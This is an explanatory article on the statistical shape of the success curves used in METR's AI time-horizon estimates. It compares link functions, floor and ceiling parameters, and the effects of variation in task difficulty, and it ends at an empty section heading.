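# The shape of the success curve in AI time horizon fits: link functions, floors and ceilings, and success that does not fall steadily with task length

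## What does a time horizon fit assume about the success curve?

A time horizon measures what an AI agent (an AI system together with the software that lets it act) can do by how long tasks take people. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper reported that the horizon of the best agents had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and people now often cite the plot of that trend when they argue about how quickly AI is advancing.

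METR infers an agent's time horizon from a curve that relates the agent's chance of success on a task to how long the task takes a human. METR chose the general shape of that curve before fitting it to any agent.

### From task runs to a horizon

The calculation starts with a suite of tasks, each with a human time t. To estimate t, METR times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as they attempt the tasks, discards the failed attempts, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Thomas Kwa, in a January 2026 note for METR, estimates that an arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher. Discarding failures probably makes the human times too short, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the human attempts succeed.

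An agent then attempts every task several times. The 2025 paper reports about eight runs per task, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports six. Each run counts as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets a threshold near human performance and counts any score that reaches it as a pass.

The suite that METR adopted in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has three parts.

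| Part | Tasks | Human time | An example |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (single-step "software atomic actions") | 66 | about 1 to 30 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names (3 seconds) |
| HCAST (software, machine learning and security tasks) | 157 | about 1 minute to 30 hours | Write a script that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes) |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 5 | 8 hours, fixed by design | Repair a language model with scrambled embeddings |

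The suite has 228 tasks in total, which Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, count as 79 families of closely related tasks, such as crosswords of different sizes. Task lengths are unevenly spread, with a gap between the SWAA tasks and most of HCAST, and no task takes longer than 30 hours. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable measurement of human time and relies on an expert's estimate. Only five of the 31 tasks that METR (2026) lists at eight hours or more have measured human times.

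METR published newer results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes the added tasks as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. METR's comparison of curve shapes and Nguyen and Fithian's both predate this update and are based on TH1.1.

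With the runs in hand, METR fits one logistic regression per agent. For a task with human time t, the agent's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Two numbers describe each agent. The first, h, is the 50% horizon: put t = h and the formula gives 1/(1 + 1). The second, β, is the slope, and it sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve looks simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

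ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln h − β ln t

The left-hand side is the logit of p. On the logit scale, then, the success curve is a straight line in log human time, with slope −β. (Nguyen and Fithian use logarithms to base 2, so their slope is about 0.69 times this β.)

To find h and β, the software looks for the pair that makes the agent's passes and failures most probable. It maximises a weighted log-likelihood,

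Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over tasks, S is the agent's observed success rate on a task, and w is 1/√n for a task in a family of n. Sixteen variants of one puzzle therefore carry as much weight together as four unrelated tasks. Confident misses are expensive under this rule. If an agent fails every run of a task on which the curve gave it a 99.9% chance, the log-likelihood drops by 6.9 (before weighting), against 0.7 if the curve had given it 50%. Until March 2026 the software also applied a penalty on steep slopes, which METR has since corrected as a mistake.

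METR calculates its confidence intervals by resampling task families, then tasks, then runs, and refitting the curve each time. For Claude Opus 4.5, the estimated horizon was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Every refit uses the same two-parameter formula, so the intervals reflect uncertainty from the choice of tasks in the suite but not uncertainty about the shape of the curve.

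Once h and β are known, turning the formula round gives the horizon at any success level p:

t_p = h (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Take an agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1. For an 80% success rate, 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, and a quarter of 60 minutes is 15 minutes. A flatter slope spreads the levels much further apart:

| Success level | Horizon if h = 60 minutes, β = 1 | Horizon if h = 60 minutes, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
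| 99% | 36 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 20% | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| 10% | 9 hours | 39 hours |

Both slopes are realistic. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1. In Barry's March 2026 research note for METR, Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. That is a ratio of about ten, which corresponds to a slope near 0.6.

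The 99% horizon in the top row of the table is calculated from the fitted curve rather than measured. Kwa estimates that measuring it would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of human time, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or mislabelled. TH1.1 has 228 tasks in total. The 39-hour horizon at the other end of the table is longer than any task in the suite, and METR already marks 50% horizons above 16 hours as unreliable.

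The 50% is an average success rate over tasks as long as the agent's horizon, so the agent's chance of success on any one of those tasks can be far from 50%. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, it passed every run on about a third, failed every run on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Four assumptions in one formula

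The formula makes four assumptions about how success depends on human time. They are logically separate, so evidence against one need not count against the others.

The fit first assumes that the success curve is symmetric around the horizon. An agent's chance of failing a task a tenth as long as its horizon equals its chance of passing a task ten times as long. In the worked example, where the horizon is 60 minutes, the agent fails 20% of 15-minute tasks and passes 20% of 4-hour tasks. A steeper slope with the same horizon would lower both percentages equally. The symmetry comes from the link function, which turns a probability into a quantity that can lie on a straight line. METR uses the logit. A probit or Cauchy link keeps the symmetry but changes the tails, whereas a Weibull curve is asymmetric. The logit is popular mainly because it is convenient, and nothing about software engineering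 favors it over other links.

In the formula, the success rate approaches 100% as task length approaches zero, and 0% as tasks grow longer. It therefore can't represent an agent that fails one trivial task in a hundred for reasons unrelated to length, or one that passes hard tasks by guessing. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that some SWAA questions are multiple choice, with a 25% chance of a correct guess, but they judge that ignoring this affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3. Failures on easy tasks could matter more for recent agents, because the log-likelihood drops sharply when an agent fails a task on which the curve puts success near 100%. Barry tries a version with a ceiling of 99.5%.

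The straight line assumes that every doubling of human time divides the odds of success by the same factor, 2^β. With β = 1, the odds halve between 4 and 8 seconds, and they halve again between 8 and 16 hours. A suite that runs from multiple-choice questions to multi-day engineering is unlikely to follow this rule exactly, but there is some evidence that METR's tasks follow it roughly. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates the difficulty of these tasks from the agents' results alone, then compares it with human times. A straight line in log human time accounts for 81% of the variance in difficulty, and each extra unit of difficulty goes with about 2.3 times as much human time. That supports the line as an overall description. But the human times span five orders of magnitude, and a good fit over such a range can hide a local bend. Nguyen and Fithian report one between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty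 hardly changes.

Finally, the fit assumes that success always falls as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian state this as a structural assumption. They define the success curve as average success over tasks of human time t and require it to be strictly decreasing, so that each success level matches exactly one human time. Without this requirement, the horizon can be ambiguous. If success dropped below 50% at 10 minutes, rose above it at 20, and dropped below it again at an hour, the curve would cross 50% three times, and nothing in the definition would determine which crossing to report. A two-parameter logistic cannot produce this pattern even if the data contain it. Fitting one would give a smooth decline through the middle of the data and a single horizon.

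We can't tell from one agent's results whether the link is asymmetric or the line is bent, because an asymmetric S over a straight line and a symmetric S over a bent line can produce exactly the same success curve. Comparing agents helps, because a bend that comes from the tasks should appear at the same human time for every agent, while one that comes from the link should appear at the same success level, and therefore at longer tasks for agents with longer horizons.

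### The item response family

METR's curve has close relatives in educational testing, where item response models predict whether a test-taker will answer a question correctly. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability and each question one parameter, its difficulty, and puts the difference between the two through a logistic curve. The two-parameter version adds a slope for each question, because some questions separate strong from weak test-takers more sharply than others. A third parameter adds a floor, for people who guess. A fourth adds a ceiling, for able people who slip on easy questions. With log human time in the place of difficulty, the full form is

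p = c + (d − c) / (1 + (t/h\*)^β)

where c is the floor and d the ceiling. Setting c = 0 and d = 1 gives back METR's curve. The star on h\* is a warning: h\* is the human time at which success is halfway between floor and ceiling, and this equals the 50% horizon only when c and d add up to 1. In general the horizon at level p is

t_p = h\* ((d − p)/(p − c))^(1/β)

and it exists only if p lies between c and d. An agent that fails 2% of tasks at every length has no 99% horizon at all, however good it otherwise is.

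Kwa and colleagues changed the two-parameter item response model in two ways. Each question's difficulty is normally estimated from the pattern of answers, but METR sets it in advance as the logarithm of human time. METR also gives each agent its own slope, whereas in educational testing each question has its own.

They give practical reasons for this. Estimating task difficulties from results requires fitting all agents and tasks together, so adding one agent to the dataset can change another's score. METR fits each agent separately. Its fit also expresses the result in minutes or hours, while an item response model gives an abstract ability score that still has to be converted. And because there are far fewer agents than tasks, one slope per agent requires fewer parameters than one per task.

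The fit defines difficulty by task length, so it treats all one-hour tasks as equally hard, even if one defeats nearly every agent and another is easy for all of them. Each agent also has its own slope, so two agents' curves can cross, and the agent with the longer 50% horizon may have the shorter 80% horizon. If all agents shared one slope, their ranking would be the same at every success level.

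### Why the 80% horizon depends on the 50% horizon

METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons side by side, but both come from the same fitted curve. For p = 0.8 the inversion formula becomes h/4^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by a number that depends only on the slope. Results on tasks of every length help determine both h and β, and no separate parameter describes the top of the curve.

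Kwa's January note points out that an agent's 80% horizon can fall when the agent gets better at the long tasks it rarely solves. Suppose the agent with h = 60 minutes and β = 1 starts to pass many more tasks of ten hours or longer, while its results on shorter tasks stay the same. The curve has only two parameters, so it fits the new successes by moving to the right and flattening. If the new fit had h = 90 minutes and β = 0.6, the 80% horizon would be about 9 minutes, down from 15. The agent would look less reliable on short tasks even though it had done no worse on any of them.

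Kwa writes that some kind of spline (a flexible curve made of joined pieces), with a logit link and a constraint that it never rises, would describe the data better than the two-parameter curve. He recommends it to anyone who wants horizons at higher success levels and has a large enough benchmark. He gives four reasons why METR had not switched. The 80% horizon was something of an afterthought, a check on the main result. METR wanted a method that people could easily understand. The suite has too few tasks to support more than a couple of extra parameters. And reproducing the analysis takes something like 300,000 logistic fits, most of them for the confidence intervals, so the extra time from a slower method would add up.

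These reasons make sense given the purpose of the 2025 paper. Kwa says the most important numbers were how fast horizons grow and when they might reach a month of work, and he puts little weight on the exact horizon of any one agent. An error in the curve's shape that moved all horizons by a similar factor would not change the growth rate. The reasons are weaker for someone who wants to know whether a particular agent can be trusted with 20-minute tasks.

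Of the four reasons, only the shortage of tasks affects whether a more flexible curve would be more accurate, and it matters most when each agent gets its own extra parameters. Nguyen and Fithian avoid much of this problem by having 26 agents share a single bend.

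## How do logistic, probit and other S-shaped curves differ?

Besides METR's logit, three link functions matter for time horizons: the probit, the Cauchy link, and the complementary log-log, which gives the Weibull curve. All four produce an S-shaped curve in log human time. The curves are similar near the middle but give different success rates for tasks far shorter or far longer than the horizon.

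We can imagine that an agent has a reach on each task, meaning the longest human time it can manage on that occasion, and that this reach varies at random. The agent succeeds when its reach exceeds the task length t. The success curve is then the probability that the reach is longer than t, and choosing a link amounts to choosing a probability distribution for the logarithm of the reach. The narrower the distribution, the steeper the curve. *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models* (Koenker and Yoon, 2006) describes this correspondence between links and distributions in general.

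### The four links

| Link | Straight-line form | Success curve | Distribution of log reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | ln(p/(1 − p)) = β ln(h/t) | 1/(1 + (t/h)^β) | Logistic |
| Probit | Φ⁻¹(p) = β ln(h/t) | Φ(β ln(h/t)) | Normal |
| Cauchy | tan(π(p − ½)) = β ln(h/t) | ½ + arctan(β ln(h/t))/π | Cauchy |
| Complementary log-log | ln(−ln p) = κ ln(t/s) | exp(−(t/s)^κ) | Extreme-value |

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. The slopes in the first three rows are on different scales, so a β of 0.6 means something different for each link.

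The last row is the least obvious. To see where its straight line comes from, start with the Weibull curve and undo it one operation at a time:

p = exp(−(t/s)^κ)

ln p = −(t/s)^κ

−ln p = (t/s)^κ

ln(−ln p) = κ ln t − κ ln s

The right-hand side is now a straight line in log human time, with slope κ. The constant s is the human time at which success equals 1/e, or about 37%, so it is somewhat longer than the 50% horizon. The horizon at success level p is s(−ln p)^(1/κ), which gives h = s(ln 2)^(1/κ) at 50%. Survival analysts use the same curve for the time until a patient dies or a machine part breaks, so some researchers read it as describing agents that fail partway through a task.

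Koenker and Yoon write the complementary log-log link as ln(−ln(1 − π)), where π is the probability of some event. This link gives the Weibull curve only if π is the probability of failure. Applying it to success by mistake gives a different curve, p = 1 − exp(−(s/t)^κ), which is skewed in the opposite direction.

### Symmetry and tails

The logistic, normal and Cauchy distributions are symmetric, so their success curves approach 100% in the same way as they approach 0%. The extreme-value distribution behind the Weibull curve has a longer tail towards short reaches than towards long ones, so as tasks get longer, success starts to fall from 100% early and gradually, then approaches 0% quickly.

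The symmetric curves differ from one another in how fast failures disappear as tasks get easier. Write x for β ln(h/t), the distance below the horizon on the log scale, multiplied by the slope. For large x, the chance of failing is approximately

- e^(−x) under the logistic curve, an exponential fall;
- e^(−x²/2)/(x√(2π)) under the probit curve, which falls faster than any exponential;
- 1/(πx) under the Cauchy curve, so halving the failure rate takes twice the distance.

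On short tasks, the Weibull curve behaves like the logistic. The Weibull failure rate is close to (t/s)^κ and the logistic failure rate is close to (t/h)^β, so each shrinks by a constant factor every time the task gets ten times shorter. Beyond the horizon, the logistic success rate falls off as (h/t)^β, while the Weibull success rate falls as exp(−(t/s)^κ), which is eventually faster.

### One agent under four curves

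Claude Opus 4.6 is a good test case because its horizon is long enough to leave a wide range of task lengths below it. METR's March 2026 note gives a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and implies an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, before any correction for noise in the human times.

Each of the four curves has two parameters, so exactly one version of each passes through both points. For the logistic curve, the slope is ln 4/ln(719/70) = 0.595, with times in minutes. The 99% horizon is then 719 minutes divided by 99^(1/0.595), or about 19 seconds. For the Weibull curve, κ is ln(ln 0.5/ln 0.8)/ln(719/70) = 0.487. Apart from the two fixed rows, the values in the table below come from calculations like these and are not METR results.

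| Success level | Probit | Logistic | Weibull | Cauchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 8 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 0.06 seconds | practically zero |
| 99% | 69 seconds | 19 seconds | 7 seconds | practically zero |
| 95% | 7.6 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 3.4 minutes | 1 second |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 18 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes |
| 80% (fixed) | 70 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes | 70 minutes |
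| 50% (fixed) | 11 h 59 min | 11 h 59 min | 11 h 59 min | 11 h 59 min |
| 20% | 123 hours | 123 hours | 68 hours | 123 hours |
| 10% | 416 hours | 481 hours | 141 hours | 2,190 hours |

The choice of curve hardly matters between the two fixed points. For example, all four curves give success rates between 69% and 72% on 3-hour tasks. They differ much more at the 99% level, where the horizons range from over a minute down to 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ seconds for the Cauchy curve, which effectively means that the agent has no 99% horizon under that curve.

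The spread comes from differences in the tail rates. When tasks shrink from one minute to six seconds, the failure rate drops by a factor of 13 under the probit curve, 4 under the logistic, 3 under the Weibull and only 1.3 under the Cauchy, which still has the agent failing 6% of six-second tasks. The logistic and Weibull columns differ, even though their failure rates have the same form on short tasks, because the exponent is 0.60 for the logistic and 0.49 for the Weibull. The Weibull curve drops more steeply beyond the horizon, so the version that passes through both points has to be shallower below it.

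The bottom two rows show the asymmetry. Under any of the symmetric curves, success falls to 20% at 123 hours, which is as far above the horizon (in log time) as the 80% point is below it. Under the Weibull curve, success falls to 20% at 68 hours. At 30 hours, the upper limit of TH1.1, the four curves give success rates of 34% to 37%, so we can't learn much from Claude Opus 4.6's results about which curve is right.

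The 99% horizon depends heavily on the direction of the asymmetry. Applying the complementary log-log to success instead of failure, with the curve still passing through the same two points, gives a 99% horizon of 3.8 minutes, 32 times the Weibull figure. By comparison, swapping the logit for the probit changes the 99% horizon by a factor of less than four. METR notes that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. This supports the curves with heavier tails on short tasks, although a small rate of failure unrelated to length would look similar in the data.

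Toxicologists have the same problem when they estimate safe doses. Several curves can fit the results at high doses about equally well, but their estimates of the dose that carries a very small risk can differ by a factor of ten or more.

### Why data near the middle cannot separate logit from probit

Any smooth symmetric S-curve is nearly straight around its midpoint, so adjusting the slope removes most of the difference between two such curves there. Aranda-Ordaz (1980), in *Transformations to Additivity for Binary Data*, shows that for probabilities between 25% and 75%, the logit of p is close to 4p − 2, a straight line in p. At 75%, the logit is 1.10 and the line gives 1.00. At 90%, the logit is 2.20 and the line gives 1.60, so the approximation is no longer close.

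In the worked example, the logistic and probit curves never differ by more than 0.4 percentage points between the 50% and 80% horizons. At 18 minutes, the logistic curve is at 90% and the probit curve at about 91%. Distinguishing 90% from 91% by two standard errors takes 3,600 independent observations. Easier tasks are more informative because the curves differ more there in relative terms. On one-minute tasks, the failure rate is 2.0% under the logistic curve and 0.9% under the probit. Distinguishing those rates by the same standard takes about 650 independent tasks, nearly three times as many as TH1.1 contains. Even then, a few broken tasks would spoil the comparison.

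Chambers and Cox (1967), in *Discrimination between alternative binary response models*, considered experiments at three dose levels and calculated how often a significance test would reject a logistic curve when the true curve was normal (probit), and the reverse. They also worked out which dose spacing best separates the curves, but still found that telling them apart with "even modest sensitivity" takes about 1,000 observations.

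Choosing between logit and probit links from data remains difficult. *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models* (Giles, 2016) summarises a 2010 study by Chen and Tsurumi that compared five criteria for making this choice. None worked well when successes and failures were about equally common. With unbalanced data, only two worked well, including the widely used Akaike information criterion, and only in samples of at least 1,000.

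With six to eight runs per task, METR has between 1,400 and 1,800 runs for each agent, which seems to meet that requirement. But the classical calculations assume independent observations, and repeated runs of one task often all pass or all fail. The effective sample size is therefore closer to the number of tasks, or even to the 79 task families. Pooling agents adds less information than the number of runs suggests, because the 24,008 runs that Zhao (2026) counts in the public TH1.1 data, in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, all use the same 228 tasks. METR also can't choose task lengths to separate the links, as Chambers and Cox could choose doses, because long tasks are expensive to build and time.

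Even so, not all links are interchangeable. Koenker and Yoon call the inference that they are a misapprehension, and set out to correct it. They place the probit and Cauchy links in one family by giving the log reach a Student t distribution, whose degrees of freedom, ν, control the weight of the tails. The distribution is Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the normal as ν grows. The logistic curve is close to the member of this family with ν around 8.

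Koenker and Yoon simulated tests for distinguishing Student t curves with different degrees of freedom, ν, where ν = 1 is the Cauchy curve. With 500 observations, the tests distinguished ν = 1 from ν = 6 more than 90% of the time, but ν = 1 from ν = 2 only about half the time. The latter figure rose to about 80% with 1,000 observations. Above about ν = 6, they found it difficult to distinguish the t curves from the probit. A task suite somewhat larger than METR's could therefore plausibly rule the Cauchy curve in or out, but it would not settle the choice between logit and probit.

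They also measured how much error comes from fitting the wrong link. When the true link was Cauchy, a probit fitted to 500 observations missed the success probabilities by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 1.6 points for a Cauchy fit. When the true distribution had ν = 6, the Cauchy fit missed by 3.3 points and the probit by 1.3. In both cases, the wrong curve's largest error averaged about 17 to 19 points.

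### Families that contain several links

One can also estimate the link from the data by adding a parameter that moves smoothly from one link to another. Aranda-Ordaz's thesis proposes a symmetric family that is the logit at λ = 0, very close to the probit near λ = 0.4, and a straight line in the probability at λ = 1. That straight line, drawn through the two points for Claude Opus 4.6, would put the 99% horizon at 16 minutes. Every other member of the family has lighter tails than the logit, so no value of λ can fit agents that fail easy tasks more often than the logistic curve allows. Koenker and Yoon's t family is better suited to that case because it runs from the probit, through something like the logit, to the heavy-tailed Cauchy and beyond.

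One of their examples, however, suggests that an estimate of heavy tails can reflect some other error in the assumed shape, even when its interval is fairly narrow. They fitted the t family to data on workers quitting a factory, with quit dates simulated from a Weibull-type hazard model, which the t family does not contain. The estimate of ν was 0.43 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.93), which means tails even heavier than the Cauchy's.

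Aranda-Ordaz's asymmetric family is more useful here, because it connects METR's curve to its main asymmetric rival. Applied to the chance of failure, it gives the success curve

p = (1 + λ(t/s)^β)^(−1/λ)

With λ = 1 this is the log-logistic curve, and as λ approaches 0 it becomes the Weibull. If the curve passes through the same two points as before, the 99% horizon is 7 seconds in the Weibull limit, 12 seconds at λ = 0.5, 19 seconds at λ = 1 and 41 seconds at λ = 2. A researcher could estimate λ to show how much the data favour either curve, instead of comparing two separate fits. Aranda-Ordaz also derives a test of λ = 1 that needs only the output of an ordinary logistic fit, so anyone with METR's public data could run it.

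Fumiko Samejima's logistic positive exponent model, from educational testing, raises a logistic curve to a power ξ. Apart from a rescaling of human time, this is the formula above with ξ = 1/λ. When ξ is a whole number, the model gives the agent's chance of success if a task consisted of ξ independent parts, each with the same log-logistic chance of success, and the agent had to get all of them right. Having many parts would bring the success curve closer to the Weibull. METR's data don't record such parts, so for now this interpretation is only a possible reason to expect asymmetry.

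The clearest evidence about λ would come from tasks well past the horizon, where Weibull and log-logistic curves are easiest to tell apart on a complementary log-log plot. On that scale a Weibull curve is a straight line, and Zhao gives the slope of a log-logistic curve as βu/((1 + u) ln(1 + u)), where u = (t/h)^β. This slope is close to β for very short tasks, falls to 72% of β at the horizon, and keeps falling. Easy tasks alone therefore can't separate the two curves.

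The strongest agents are therefore the least useful for telling the curves apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate on 30-hour tasks is 37% under the logistic curve and 34% under the Weibull. An agent with a ten-minute horizon and the same slopes would pass 4% of those tasks under the logistic and 0.02% under the Weibull. Of the 31 tasks that METR lists at eight hours or more, that agent would pass between one and three under the logistic and probably none under the Weibull. One or two tasks with badly overestimated human times could easily produce a difference that small.

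Other families have two shape parameters. Koenker and Yoon attribute to Pregibon a family with one parameter for tail weight and another for skewness. Prentice proposed a class in *Biometrics* whose two parameters also control tail weight and skewness, and which includes the logistic, normal and extreme-value curves as special cases. He used it to improve estimates of critical doses, the counterpart of horizons in toxicology. Stukel's generalised logistic model of 1988 instead has a separate shape parameter for each half of the curve. In principle, this would suit time horizons well, because results on ten-hour tasks would then have less influence on the shape of the curve at ten seconds.

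Two-parameter families have a weaker record in practice. *Parametric link modification of both tails in binary regression* proposes another such family, but notes that in the real-data examples published up to then, only one-parameter families had improved the fit significantly. A simulation by Koenker and Yoon suggests why. They generated 500 observations from a simple logistic curve and fitted Pregibon's family to them. The confidence region for the two shape parameters covered most of the distributions they had plotted to illustrate the family, including strongly skewed ones. With 228 tasks, METR's data could probably support at most a single asymmetry parameter common to all agents.

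## What does variation among tasks of equal length do to the curve?

METR's curve treats tasks of equal length as equally hard, so it describes an average over tasks that can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. Averaging makes the curve shallower and shortens the 80% horizon relative to the 50% horizon. Errors in the human times have a similar effect, because the tasks METR lists at one hour then include some that really take 20 minutes and others that take three hours.

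### Averaging over easy and hard tasks

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, and tasks of every length come in three equally common kinds. Standard tasks are of average difficulty for their length. Easy tasks are as difficult as standard tasks a quarter as long, and hard tasks are as difficult as standard tasks four times as long. Within each kind, success follows a logistic curve with a steep slope (β = 2).

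| Human time | Easy | Standard | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.998% | 99.97% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| 15 minutes | 99.6% | 94% | 50% | 81% |
| 60 minutes | 94% | 50% | 6% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 6% | 0.4% | 19% |

Averaging over easy, standard and hard tasks leaves the 50% horizon at 60 minutes. At 15 minutes, though, the agent passes 94% of standard tasks but only 81% of all tasks. The hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy tasks raise it, because the success rate on easy tasks can be at most 6 percentage points higher than on standard ones.

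The logistic curve that passes through the averages at 15 and 60 minutes has a slope of about 1.06, roughly half the slope within each kind of task. It also gives a failure rate of 1.3% on one-minute tasks, where the true average is 0.16%. So the averaged curve is not logistic, and mixtures of logistic curves with different midpoints generally aren't.

The averaged curve is still logistic, however, if difficulty follows the bridge distribution, which Wang and Louis introduced in 2003. *A generalized linear mixed model for longitudinal binary data* (2011) describes this distribution as having heavier tails than the normal but lighter tails than the logistic. Averaging multiplies the curve's slope by a factor φ between 0 and 1. A logistic curve can therefore fit the data perfectly even if tasks of equal length differ greatly in difficulty.

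We also can't tell from the curve how much tasks of the same length differ. Under the bridge distribution, the averaged success rate depends only on φ times the slope for individual tasks, so steep curves with a wide spread of difficulty produce the same average as shallow curves with no spread. Repeated attempts at the same task can separate the two cases, because φ also determines how strongly their results agree, as *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) explains. In METR's data, an agent's runs on a task are unanimous (all passes or all failures) 83% of the time. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that this figure would be about 60% if all tasks of the same length were alike.

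### How much averaging flattens the curve

With a probit curve and normally distributed difficulty, we can work out the flattening exactly. Let ε be the extra difficulty of a task, measured in log human time, so that a task with ε = ln 4 is as hard as an average task four times as long. The agent's chance of success on that task is

p = Φ(b(ln(h/t) − ε))

where b is the slope for individual tasks. If Z is a standard normal variable, this is the chance that Z < b(ln(h/t) − ε), or equivalently that

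Z + bε < b ln(h/t)

If ε has mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the left-hand side is normal with variance 1 + b²σ². Dividing both sides by its standard deviation gives the success rate averaged over tasks:

p = Φ(b ln(h/t) / √(1 + b²σ²))

This is another probit curve with the same 50% horizon and a slope of b/√(1 + b²σ²).

If b = 1 and σ = ln 4, averaging lowers the slope from 1 to 1/√(1 + 1.92), or 0.585. The 80% horizon is h·exp(−0.842/slope), so it falls from 43% of the 50% horizon to 24%. An agent with a 50% horizon of an hour would have an 80% horizon of 26 minutes on tasks of average difficulty, but 14 minutes on tasks in general.

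The averaged slope stays below 1/σ however large b becomes. With σ = ln 4, an agent's 80% horizon can be at most 31% of its 50% horizon, and it reaches that limit only if its result on every task is completely predictable.

A spread of this size explains only part of why recent curves are so flat. A logistic curve with slope β implies that the log of an agent's reach (the longest task it can manage on a given occasion) has a variance of π²/(3β²). For Claude Opus 4.6, whose slope is near 0.6, this variance is about 9.3, of which a spread of σ = ln 4 accounts for only 1.9. The rest could come from chance differences between runs, errors in the human times, or tasks that are hard for this agent in particular. The high rate of unanimous runs suggests that chance differences are not the main cause.

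The same averaging makes it hard to infer from the curve how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task, as Zhao shows.

### Typical and marginal horizons

When tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean two things, which Jonas Moss calls typical and marginal in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026). The typical 80% horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the agent has an 80% chance of passing a task of average difficulty for that length. The marginal 80% horizon is the length at which it passes 80% of randomly picked tasks of that length. If difficulty varies symmetrically around its average, the typical and marginal 50% horizons are equal.

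Moss fitted a Bayesian item response model to the TH1.1 data. It makes each task's difficulty a straight line in log human time plus a random part, and gives each task its own slope. He found that marginal 80% horizons were about ten times shorter than typical ones. For individual agents the gap can be larger:

| Agent | Typical 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Marginal 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
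| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.1 minutes | about 15 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 110 minutes | 42 minutes | about 5 minutes |

The second row comes from a comment by Kwa, who read the typical and marginal values off Moss's plot and thought the agent was Claude Opus 4.5.

Moss argued that the marginal horizon is the one that matters in practice, because it predicts success on a task when only its length is known. He also took METR's figures to be roughly typical horizons, and concluded that they overstate the length of task agents can complete at 80% success by about a factor of ten. The effect on his forecasts was much smaller, because the growth rate stays the same. If horizons keep growing exponentially, his model predicts that the typical 80% horizon will reach one month in February 2029 and the marginal one in October 2030.

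Kwa replied under Moss's post that METR's curve is closer to marginal. The data near one hour include every run on every task of about that length, whether easy or hard, and METR never calculates the average difficulty of tasks at a given length. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed. METR's fit has no term for variation in difficulty, so its slope already reflects that variation, whereas a model with such a term would have to average over it afterwards.

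Moss then withdrew the claim that METR's horizons are typical. He still doubted that they could be marginal, since METR never averages over the random differences between tasks. But Kwa and Barry are right that this averaging is unnecessary. Statisticians routinely fit a marginal logistic model by ordinary maximum likelihood, ignoring which observations belong together, as *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model* describes. The only reason METR's 80% horizon is an approximation to the marginal one, and not an exact match, is that the averaged curve may not be exactly logistic.

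Estimates of the marginal horizon still differ widely. Kwa expects it to be longer than METR's figure, because noise in the human times has made METR's curves too shallow. Barry's own Bayesian model gave marginal 80% horizons for recent agents that were about twice METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons were so short because Moss had pooled all the tasks, including those with only estimated human times. Errors in those estimates would look like variation in difficulty. Barry's definition of the horizon covers only tasks with measured times.

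Moss's estimate of the spread does not fully account for his result. He found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard as an average task 4.7 times as long. Under the probit formula, a spread of 4.7 shortens the 80% horizon by a factor of 3.7 at most, however steep the curves for individual tasks. A tenfold gap therefore needs another cause as well. One candidate is variation in slope between tasks. On a task with a very shallow slope, an agent's success rate improves little even when the task is far below the agent's ability, and a few such tasks can keep the average below 80% down to very short lengths.

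A more direct check also supports METR's figures. In his March note for METR, Barry fitted Claude Opus 4.6's results with LOESS, which estimates the success rate at each human time mainly from tasks of similar length and assumes no overall S-shape. The numbers he gives imply an 80% horizon of about 67 minutes, close to the logistic curve's 70. If the marginal horizon of the best agents were around 6 minutes, as Moss estimated shortly before, this local average should have dropped below 80% at much shorter task lengths.

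How much tasks of the same true length differ in difficulty is still disputed. Moss expected his gap to shrink once someone modelled the errors in human times properly, but thought estimates at the 80% level would depend heavily on prior assumptions.

### How noisy are the human times?

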